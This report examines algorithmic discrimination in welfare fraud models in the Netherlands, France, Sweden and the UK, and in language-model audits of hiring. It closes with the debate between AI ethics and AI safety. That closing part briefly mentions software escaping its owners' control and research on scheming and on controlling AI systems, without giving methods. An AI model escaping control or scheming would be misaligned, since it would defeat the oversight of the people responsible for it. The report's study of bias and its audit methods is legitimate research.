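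Some parents may also have been compensated in error. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that there were at least 20,000 such parents. The state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, called this report wrong and incomplete in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She wrote that postal records show that the office sent a standard letter, but not whether or how a parent replied. Settling the question would require reassessing every case, which she refuses to do because the government promised recognised parents certainty.

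Parents whose losses were larger can claim further damages, but these claims are moving slowly. More than 20,000 parents had applied by June 2026, and Palmen expected the total to reach about 26,000. The committee that used to assess the claims would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the government moved parents to two faster routes. Four in five choose the slower one, a foundation that completes about 300 claims a month but needs to complete at least 675 to finish by the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). By October the government was expected to miss that deadline, and each year of delay would cost about €200 million, as Dagblad010 reported in *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

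Parents can sue when the government is late, but on 3 June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the financial penalties judges impose for these delays no longer work as an incentive. Parents who want their losses calculated individually have to prove themselves that the benefits affair caused those losses.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

The Dutch inquiries documented a model's consequences in detail but never tested how it scored different kinds of people. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, ran such a test on a model that the city of Rotterdam used from about 2018 to 2021. The consulting firm Accenture built the model to rank welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and the city investigated roughly the top 10 percent. The journalists requested documents from the city and obtained enough to run the model themselves. They used anonymised data on residents and varied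 the characteristics of hypothetical claimants to see how the scores changed. WIRED published the results in March 2023.

*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) examined the 315 input variables of a Dutch city's welfare risk model. The city had listed the variables in a public letter along with their importance, on a scale that gives the most important variable a value of 100. A non-Dutch mother with money problems was among the highest-risk profiles, and her score rose further if she was young and spoke little Dutch.

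| Variable | Importance | Removed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100.0 | no |
| Days since the city imposed a language requirement | 15.2 | yes |
| Days excused from job-seeking for medical reasons | 13.8 | yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.4 | no |
| Mother's age at the birth of her first child | 11.2 | no |
| Number of children | 10.9 | no |
| Being a woman | 9.9 | yes |

Sex still had an influence after it was removed from the list, because a mother's age at her first birth also identifies her as a woman. Other variables recorded caseworkers' opinions, such as how well someone coped with pressure. Some recorded good reasons for missing work or appointments, including illness. Van Schie and colleagues point out that hardly any variable described conduct that could amount to fraud, and that the list omitted the amount of benefit a person received.

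The model was trained on known fraud cases, which may have reflected whom earlier investigators had chosen to check. According to the city's own audit documents, it performed little better than choosing people at random.

Van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have found the bias before launch by reading the list of variables with the history of Dutch welfare in mind. Officials had for decades treated single mothers and migrants as less deserving, and the variables reflected the same distinctions. Reading the list this way takes little effort and requires no data on outcomes. But the importance figures measure how much the model relies on a variable, not whether it raises or lowers the score, so the list alone could not have shown that young migrant mothers would receive the highest scores. The suspicious entries among the 315 variables are also easier to pick out once the bias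 is known.

The better argument for early scrutiny is that the city would have learned from the reading which groups to test. Van Schie and colleagues think numerical tests are often difficult before a system is in use. In Rotterdam, however, the journalists needed only the trained model and some residents' records for their tests, and the city had both before it investigated anyone.

### France, Sweden and the United Kingdom

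France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, has scored households for their risk of overpayment since about 2010. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net used freedom of information law to get the code for two older versions of the scoring model and published its analysis in 2023. Having a low income, being unemployed, living in a poor district and working while receiving a disability allowance all raised the score. The agency replied that it looks for all overpayments, most of which are honest mistakes, and that they are more likely when people's circumstances change often. That is plausible, because benefits that depend on income are easier to get wrong when income varies. It also means the poorest households face the most inspections even if the model is accurate. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the system.

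The evidence from Sweden is statistically stronger because it includes a random sample. Swedish parents can claim a benefit when they stay home with a sick child, and the country's social insurance agency used a model to select claims to check. The agency refused to release details, so Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained data from a government inspectorate on about 6,000 claims checked in 2017. The agency had picked some of these claims at random and the rest with the model. The journalists reported in November 2024 that the model wrongly selected women, people of foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree more often than others. The inspectorate had already concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency had rejected its analysis as flawed. In 2024 the agency maintained that its system was lawful and that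 disclosing details would help people cheat.

The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. In an internal analysis from February 2024, released under freedom of information law later that year, officials found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. They had not tested for race, sex or religion. The department said that the system remained reasonable and proportionate, and that staff always make the final decision. Staff also checked the flagged files in the Dutch case, but this did not prevent the harm.

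### Separating the model from the rules

The record suggests that software was responsible for only part of the Dutch scandal, though it often gets the blame for all of it. If the model sent staff 100 applications a month, it selected at most about 7,000 between 2013, when it was introduced, and October 2018, when the nationality indicator was removed. The government has recognised more than 43,000 victims. The comparison is rough, because the office also said that it checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8, which may have been more than 100 a month. Still, many families must have come under suspicion in other ways, for instance through investigations of childcare organisations. Amnesty International itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

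The model affected which parents came under suspicion, while the rules determined how much they had to repay. If the benefits office had replaced the model with a lottery, non-Dutch parents would no longer have faced extra checks because of it, but anyone with a missing signature would still have owed the full amount, with no right to pay in instalments and little chance of winning an appeal. If the office had kept the model but reclaimed only what people actually owed, non-Dutch parents would still have unfairly received more letters than others, but no one would have lost a home over a missing signature. The office's director told the regulator that the model was supposed to catch mistakes early and so spare parents large repayments, which it might have done under different rules.

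The choice of model still mattered because harsh rules do more damage to a group that the model selects more often, and the Dutch rules already cost poorer families more.

Most of these systems search for money that claimants owe the state, and most of the claimants are poor, though the Swedish benefit goes to parents at every income level. Both Dutch models were trained on the results of earlier checks, which risks selective labels and feedback loops. The French agency avoided part of this problem by training its model on randomly chosen claims. None of the authorities published a test for bias before using its model. Claimants generally could not find out why they were under suspicion, so they had little basis for an appeal.

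The cases do not show how many welfare systems share these features. Van Schie and colleagues list eight Dutch government systems with known discriminatory elements, but nobody has a matching list of systems that investigators examined and found fair. Figures from complaints have the same weakness. Lawyers reported on 397 clients whom the Dutch student finance agency had accused of fraud, and 97 percent of these students had a migration background. That is a good reason to investigate the agency, but it doesn't show how the agency treated everyone it checked, because the figure covers only the lawyers' clients.

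A reliable estimate would require authorities to test all their systems, including those that have caused no scandal. The Dutch tax authority has only recently begun to plan for this. In August 2025, almost four years after the fine, the data protection authority asked it for a plan to test its automated selection tools (Ministerie van Financiën, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie*, 2025). The tax authority delivered the plan in December, and the data protection authority sent back its assessment in February 2026 (*Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, 2026).

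## Experiments with language models that judge people

Journalists could test Rotterdam's fraud model only after obtaining it from the city. Language models are AI systems trained on text, and they can read a file and give a judgement in words. They are usually much easier to test, because developers sell access to most of them and anyone can submit the same application under two different names. Most of these experiments concern hiring, where researchers can compare the results with decades of tests on human recruiters.

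### Paired audits of human recruiters

A paired audit submits applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually a name, and compares the answers. In the best-known example, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés in reply to newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names, such as Emily and Greg, received 50 percent more callbacks than equivalent ones with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024). Employers called back about 6.5 percent of the applicants with Black names, so the gap was about 3.2 percentage points.

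In a much larger version, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent over 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, with one white and one Black name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names.

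Recent papers on language models cite the gap in this experiment as either 2.1 or 1.6 points. The 2.1 figure is the average gap across all applications, so it is the right one to compare with a language model's average gap. The 1.6 figure comes from a table that breaks the results down by other résumé details. It is the estimated gap for one reference applicant, a man under 40 who lists no associate degree, club or pronouns. One estimate of how widely the gap varies between companies is also 1.6.

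Companies varied widely around that average. The fifth of companies with the widest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A woman's name slightly helped white applicants and slightly hurt Black ones.

Most of the companies used outside software to handle applications, but differences between software providers explained little of the variation between companies. Kline and colleagues put the share at 0.1 percent, which appears to be an arithmetic error. Their standard deviations, 0.59 points between software providers and 1.85 points between companies, give about 10 percent.

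### One-word answers from fourteen models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of test on fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and the researchers drew their names from the lists in the two human experiments. They instructed the model to act as a hiring manager and decide whether the candidate should get a phone interview, answering only "yes" or "no". The prompt included the firm, job title, place and date of the advertisement, but no description of the work.

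Only pairs that receive two different answers affect the gap. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and n the number of all pairs, the gap is (b − c)/n. For GPT-3.5, the oldest model, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. To see whether chance could produce such an imbalance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which calculates

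(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

If a model favoured neither group, this number would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty. For GPT-3.5 it is 186.

Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results could easily be chance, given how many models were tested. In a similar test of thirteen models by sex, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, ten models favoured women by up to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap. The table shows eight of the models, with "n.s." for gaps that are not statistically significant.

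| Model | Released | Answered yes | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) | Black–White pairs with two different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
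| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5's gap is larger than the one at American companies because they use a figure of 1.6 percentage points for the companies. With the figure of 2.1, the two gaps are about the same size. But GPT-3.5 accepted almost everyone, so a gap of that size made a larger relative difference to a candidate's chance of rejection. It rejected about 8 percent of White-named candidates and 10 percent of Black-named ones, which made a Black-named candidate about a quarter more likely to be rejected. In the experiment with real employers, a Black-named applicant was only 3 percent more likely than a White-named one to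 get no response.

The last column shows that an average gap near zero does not mean the names had no effect on a model's answers. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in more than one in nine pairs, but the differences almost cancelled out. Some of these differences may be random. The researchers set the models always to choose the most probable word, but a model may still answer the same request differently on another day, and they report no test that repeated identical requests. GPT-oss-120b also answered yes for 13 percent of candidates in the race test and 45 percent in the test by sex, although the prompt was the same in both. The paper does not explain this difference.

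Models that favoured White names also tended to favour men, and those that favoured Black names tended to favour women. Gao and colleagues suggest that newer models have had more training to correct their answers after learning from text, and that this training first overshot and then moved closer to neutral. This would fit both the pattern and the finding by Karvonen and Marks (2025) that models favoured Black and female candidates once prompts contained realistic detail. But Gao and colleagues did not compare any model before and after such training, and only one of their fourteen models dates from 2023. They regard a preference in either direction as unfair.

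The test also differs from how an employer would use a good system. The researchers switched off the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI's newer models can do before they answer. Most of the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were small, cheap ones. The models assessed each candidate separately, while an employer usually has to choose among many.

### Separating a name from the words around it

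*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that men fared better than women when language models assessed their résumés. The researchers took 2,484 anonymous résumés from a public collection and made twelve versions of each, varying only the candidate's sex (two options) and racial or ethnic group (six options). Work history, education and skills stayed the same. For every version, five models estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation. The prompts assigned the models two roles: a recruiter working under time pressure and a senior expert with fairness training.

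When prompted to estimate a salary based on the whole profile, the models gave the male versions higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and persona. The difference ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year, or 0.98 to 2.82 percent of the average estimate for the female versions.

The versions differed in more than the name, so this result can't be attributed to the name alone. In one example, the same administrator applies as Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and as Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), a "technical" professional and "technical lead". The researchers chose these descriptions to match stereotypes, since other studies have found that recommendation letters tend to describe women as warm and men as forceful. A model might be reacting to the applicant's sex or to the different descriptions of their abilities.

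To separate the effect of the name from the effect of the words, Keita and colleagues made crossed versions of 300 of the résumés, with a man's name, title and pronouns above the female-coded words and a woman's above the male-coded words. The name effect is the difference between male and female names above the same words, and the word effect is the difference between the two sets of words below the same name. The two effects add up to the whole gap. GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so this experiment covers four models.

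| Model and persona | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded words | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41% (n.s.) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | −0.19% (n.s.) | +1.49% | +1.29% |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | +0.45% (n.s.) | +1.51% | +1.96% |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Llama, senior expert | +1.99% | +1.68% | +3.67% |
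| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |
| Mistral, senior expert | +0.47% (n.s.) | +2.85% | +3.32% |

The male-coded words raised the estimate in all eight cases, and the male name raised it significantly in four. Removing names from applications would therefore leave much of the gap.

It is less clear whether the effect of the words is discrimination. A model that values "technical lead" above "people manager" for everyone treats a man and a woman with the same résumé alike. But if women use "people manager" more often, or have managers who use it about them more often, the phrase works as a proxy for sex. The experiment exaggerates this proxy effect because in the main study every man had male-coded words and every woman had female-coded ones. If 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women had the male-coded words, and the words had the same effect for both sexes, this part of the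 gap would be a fifth as large.

The separated results also help to reconcile the two studies. GPT-4o-mini favoured women for interviews in the fourteen-model audit but gave men higher salaries in the salary study. When the wording was held equal, it showed no significant preference for a man's name and its estimates leaned slightly towards women, so most of the apparent conflict for this model comes from the descriptions. For the other models, the difference between the tasks may help explain the conflict. Comparable men and women still earn different amounts, and a model may reproduce that gap when estimating a salary, whereas choosing whom to interview doesn't call for it. Nobody has tested this explanation on the same models and résumés.

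Telling a model that it was a senior expert with fairness training did little to help. With the whole profile available, the expert persona significantly changed the salary gap only for GPT-3.5, narrowing it by $321. Telling the model to base its estimate on the name alone widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations, though that instruction directs the model to use the name.

Noise in the suggested jobs could easily be mistaken for bias. GPT-4o-mini's top five jobs often differed between the male and female versions of a résumé, but in a small check on eight résumés, the lists for men and women overlapped as much as two lists the model produced from an identical prompt. More reliably, the first job on the list was managerial more often for men, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points. Even that difference could come from the male-coded words, which included phrases such as "senior manager".

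Differences by race varied from model to model and are harder to interpret. When the researchers asked four of the models to identify the group, the models recognised the White versions as intended in only 8 percent of answers and the Native American versions in 48 percent. Most of the models tested were from 2023 and 2024, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about newer systems.

### Scores, rankings and the order of candidates

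*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) audited four newer models to see whether they were ready to screen résumés for 14 jobs in India. The researchers removed required qualifications from some résumés and added desirable ones to others, so they knew which candidates were better. This let them check whether qualifications affected the models' judgments, as well as whether names did.

Yes-or-no answers often failed the first check. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score out of 100 fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications. When asked only whether to shortlist the candidate, the same model said yes to every version every time. A model that accepts people regardless of their qualifications will also tend to accept them regardless of their names, so a yes-or-no audit can miss a bias that would appear in scores. This is a reason for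 caution about the small gaps in the fourteen-model audit, particularly for models that said yes to most candidates.

Résumé order strongly affected the models' choices. When comparing two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time when it came first. With four résumés, the models were most likely to choose the strongest when it came last. The audit did not link order to any group, but an employer could do so by accident. For instance, if people who hear about jobs through friends at the company apply earlier, sorting applications by date would put those people in the same part of every list.

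The test of names compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects because of their historical exclusion, with other surnames. Scores did not differ significantly across all résumés, but they sometimes differed widely in individual cases. GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar", whose surname the researchers classed as protected, and "Pooja Duraisamy" the same score of 85 for a complete résumé. With two qualifications removed, it gave Nadar 55 and Duraisamy 78. In another case, Nemotron-3-Ultra scored the candidate with the protected surname 23 points higher than the other.

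Roy and colleagues found these cases by searching through the results afterwards. A search through thousands of scores will always turn up some large differences, so these cases are poor evidence of caste bias. They do suggest that scores can be unstable for candidates who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, whose screening decisions are most often in doubt. An audit that gives every fictitious applicant a solid résumé would not reveal this instability.

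### Other cues, and people who follow the advice

A model can treat names equally and still react to other signs of who someone is. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested the effect of African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. According to a summary by Keita and colleagues, language models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who used the dialect. Training the models on human preferences hid the bias at the surface. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models which pass direct tests for prejudice still show stereotypes when choosing between two candidates. In another experiment, GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it listed disability-related awards.

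These findings weaken any conclusion drawn from tests that change only the applicant's name. Developers know that researchers will swap names such as Emily and Lakisha, and can train a model to pass that test. Dialect is harder to remove from an application because it can run through every sentence of a cover letter or recorded interview. Both papers predate the 2026 models, so they give a reason to test those models for the same associations but cannot show that the associations persist.

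All the experiments so far measure a model's output, but employers often leave the final choice to a person, who may not correct the model's bias. In a résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025), which Roy and colleagues cite, a language model's biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions. The field evidence is similar. Hospital doctors undid little of the bias in the health programme's scores, and Kentucky's judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

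Giving reviewers more freedom to overrule a system can lead to worse decisions. Roy and colleagues also cite research on hiring tests, in which managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired employees who left sooner. An employer that relies on human review therefore needs to test the reviewers and the model together, including with some deliberately wrong recommendations.

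### What equal résumés cannot reveal

Paired audits hold qualifications equal, so they can test whether a name changes the answer but cannot detect structural discrimination that works through schooling, work history or wealth. Suppose a model rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. Emily and Lakisha, with the same fictitious résumé, always get the same answer, and the audit finds no gap. But if 10 percent of real applicants in one group and 30 percent in the other have been out of work that long, this rule rejects three times as large a share of the second group.

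In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) designed a test that can measure both kinds of effect. They used American population statistics to build 60,800 fictitious résumés for five occupations, so that education and experience differ between groups roughly as they do among real workers. They then split the effect of group membership on the score into the part that operates through qualifications (education and years of experience) and the part that operates through proxies (name and home state).

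Suppose a model gives these average scores to profiles that combine the typical qualifications of group A or B with the typical names and addresses of either group.

| | Group A's names and addresses | Group B's names and addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's qualifications | 70 | 69 |
| Group B's qualifications | 64 | 61 |

The whole gap between real members of the two groups is 70 − 61 = 9 points. Changing only the qualifications costs 6 points with group A's names and 8 with group B's. Changing only the names and addresses costs 1 point with group A's qualifications and 3 with group B's. Since the answer depends on which change comes first, Yu and colleagues take the average of the two orders:

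path through qualifications = ½[(70 − 64) + (69 − 61)] = 7

path through names and addresses = ½[(70 − 69) + (64 − 61)] = 2.

The two paths add up to the 9 points. (A photograph could add a third, direct effect, which the full method measures separately.) A paired audit of this model would find a gap of 1 or 3 points, depending on which résumés it used, and miss most of the disadvantage.

The two paths can also have opposite effects. Some recent models give small bonuses to Black-coded names. If a model gave group B's names a bonus of 7 points, which is larger than those bonuses, the total gap in this example would vanish. Employers who checked only the average scores would find nothing wrong, even though two equally qualified people would get different scores. Yu and colleagues tested eight models, four of which can also read images, and identified five patterns of discrimination that did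 not show up in comparisons of overall outcomes.

The method depends on how well the fictitious applicants represent real ones, and they differ in two ways that probably make the disadvantage look smaller than it is. First names in the dataset depend only on sex and age, so only surnames and home states carry information about race. A name like Lakisha, which made an applicant's race obvious in the older experiments, is no more likely to belong to a Black applicant here than to anyone else of the same sex and age. The population data also cover only people who already work in the occupation. They omit anyone whom poor schooling or past discrimination kept out of it, just as a bank's repayment records omit rejected applicants.

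The path through qualifications is harder to judge. Yu and colleagues treat it as legally permissible because American law lets employers justify a disparity by showing that it arises from what the job requires, though they add that this interpretation depends on the legal and social context. This defence does not necessarily cover every qualification on a résumé. The company in *Griggs* lost because its test did not measure skills that the jobs required. An employer whose model favours applicants with a degree, for work that people do equally well without one, could lose for the same reason, even if names have no effect on the model's results.

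## The arguments for acting early, and the objections

Courts, hospitals and welfare offices have used systems that disadvantaged some groups, and designers could have found several of the faults before launch. Advocates of early action still have to explain why fairness cannot wait and why it deserves attention that could go to other problems with AI. They give four main reasons: people are suffering now, the harm grows, systems become hard to change, and whoever writes the first tests decides what later counts as safe. The most thorough objection comes from Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the field's standard textbook, who now doubts that fairness is a property of algorithms.

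### Harm that is happening now

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023), an extract from a book, Buolamwini argues that AI systems already contribute to false arrests, wrong diagnoses and refusals of loans, jobs and housing. She considers these harms more pressing than hypothetical ones because they are real, and says that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws money and lawmakers' attention away from them. She concludes that the existing harms need action now, especially because marginalised people face the greatest risk.

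There is good evidence that automated decisions are already causing harm, although the rules around the software often contribute, as they did in the Dutch benefits scandal. This harm is a reason to act quickly, but not in itself a reason to concentrate on design. Someone whom a system wrongly refused last week needs an official to reopen the case, and a better design process for the next system will not help them. Present harm supports a focus on design only if today's designers are likely to repeat the same faults. That is plausible for welfare systems, since none of the European authorities whose systems journalists and regulators examined had published a test for bias before using those systems.

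The comparison with hypothetical harms is weaker. Danger depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, which is why people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. Buolamwini also describes the hypothetical systems as "sentient", but software could escape its owners' control without being conscious. Her case for acting on discrimination doesn't need the comparison, because a serious and avoidable harm is worth preventing even if a worse one exists.

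### Harm that spreads and accumulates

Buolamwini writes that losing access to health care, housing or work leaves "generational scars". Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, add that harm can reach a massive scale because organisations deploy AI systems so widely. Together these points support a second argument for preventing faults rather than repairing them later. One faulty system judges many people, and a person it wrongly refuses is more likely to be in difficulty at the next decision, so the harm grows faster than the number of mistakes.

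How much faster depends on how often one refusal leads to another. Suppose each wrongful refusal causes q further refusals on average, for example because someone who cannot get a loan falls behind on rent and then fails a landlord's check. The total number of refusals that follow from one mistake, including the mistake itself, is

1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), if q is less than 1.

With q at 0.2 the total is 1.25, and with q at 0.5 it is 2. The harm grows without limit only if q is 1 or more. None of the studies of courts, hospitals, tax audits or welfare offices measured anything like q, so compounding is better established in models of feedback loops than in practice. Delay does harm even if q is zero, since a system that wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year will have wrongly refused 5,000 after five years. A high q would mainly affect the choice of remedy, by strengthening the case for breaking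 the links between decisions, for instance by forbidding landlords to count an old refusal against an applicant.

Scale can also speed up correction, a benefit missing from the argument. A single correction to a widely used system reaches everyone assessed with it, whereas correcting the habits of thousands of separate recruiters or doctors could take decades. In the American health programme, changing what the system was trained to predict removed most of the measured racial gap in a national test. Scale is a good reason to test a system early, whether or not it turns out to be harmful.

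### Systems that become hard to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. In the essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, published the same year, the political theorist Langdon Winner similarly argued that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, because their choices later become fixed in equipment, investment and habit.

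One of Winner's examples is a tomato-harvesting machine developed at the University of California. It was rough on soft tomatoes, so breeders produced tougher ones. The machine made economic sense only on large farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600 in little more than a decade. Winner did not think anyone had plotted against small farmers. By the time the losses were obvious, the plants, the farms and the workforce had adapted to the machine.

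The corresponding argument about automated decisions is that designers should settle questions of fairness before launch, because an agency will reorganise its staff, records and budget around its software, and every later change will then cost more. Collingridge's dilemma also complicates that conclusion, because designers know least before launch. Researchers found the flaw in the health programme's label only after they compared the scores with patients' medical records. Collingridge recommended keeping decisions easy to correct, since nobody can foresee all their consequences.

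Past cases suggest that the software is often the easiest part to change. The Dutch benefits office stopped using nationality in its risk model once retraining showed that nationality no longer helped. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) describes how Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women, and how police in the United Kingdom altered a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He adds that none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it.

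Laws, budgets and debts last longer than models. The heavy auditing of low-income American taxpayers goes back to a political deal in 1997, and the Dutch government is still compensating parents eight years after the benefits office dropped the nationality indicator. An agency with limited time before launch should probably spend less of it on perfecting the model and more on things that will be hard to change later, such as the penalty for people it flags, the right of appeal, the records it will need to check results, and a contract that lets it leave the supplier.

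### Who decides what counts as safe

The fourth argument concerns research and regulation as a whole. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, observe that AI developers, government institutes and research charities now choose which risks to test for, what counts as progress and which failures require action. Those tests influence which research gets funded and published. Harms left out now may remain excluded, so people who care about racial harm should get it included in the definition of safety before that definition becomes difficult to change.

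Their clearest evidence comes from the safety frameworks of leading AI companies, which specify the dangerous model abilities that would trigger extra safeguards. Most of the frameworks cover help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no trigger for discrimination. The two exceptions are NVIDIA's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

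To see whether research has the same gap, Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted a paper as AI ethics if it mainly concerned harms to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, and as AI safety if it mainly concerned aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems.

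| | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| All papers, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Uses evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Abstract names Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 | 77 |

Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, 6 of them in passing. Silva and Oduro warn that this pattern follows partly from their definitions, which assign research on social bias in language models to ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem. They therefore offer three further measures that they consider independent of the classification. One of these, the count of safety papers that mention race, is not fully independent, because the definitions had already assigned many of the papers most likely to mention race to ethics. The other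 two are more robust. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe the harm in safety terms, and 55 percent appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5 percent of all the papers.

Ethics research nearly quadrupled over the same period, so a different label does not mean the subject was neglected. The division is a problem when one field's work causes the harm that the other studies. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that filters for toxic language, and training meant to align models with human values, can disadvantage speakers of African American English. These papers all described the problem as an ethical one, so the engineers who build such filters may never see them.

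The figures also do not show that published research on catastrophic risk has crowded out research on discrimination. Only 28 of the safety papers are mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers study how models work inside, how to attack them or how to train them to behave well. The count excludes preprints and company reports, where researchers publish much of their work on catastrophic risk, so it probably understates the amount of that work.

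### The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

The competition for attention became a public quarrel in 2023, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now. That May, leading researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* replied that people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today.

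AI safety and AI ethics researchers work largely apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed co-authorship at twelve conferences and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure is 73.5 percent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers alone. Both are lower than the overall figure because each calculation includes all the collaborations between the two fields. Out of 100 collaborations, about 47 were within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the collaborations would have been between the two.

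The two fields are less separate in what people study. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had published work that matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also report that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the camps, which they take as a sign that the links are fragile. But the figure was still 53 percent when they assigned authors to the camps at random, so most of it reflects how co-authorship works in general.

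Open hostility between AI ethics and AI safety is rare in the research itself. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score 3,536 papers from the two fields on how much they engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4 percent as disengaged and 32 papers as confrontational, most of them from ethics. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring also counts as disengaged any paper on a narrow technical subject that had no reason to mention the other field. The two fields share several problems, including unreliable benchmarks, opaque models and weak regulation.

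Brauner and Chan, who helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, argue that the two kinds of harm have common causes: engineers do not know how to make AI systems reliably do what their makers intend, and competition rewards companies for releasing systems without enough checks. One example they give of the first cause is the American health programme, whose designers wanted to find the sickest patients but whose software found those whose care cost the most. They propose independent audits, public oversight of computing power and data, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects.

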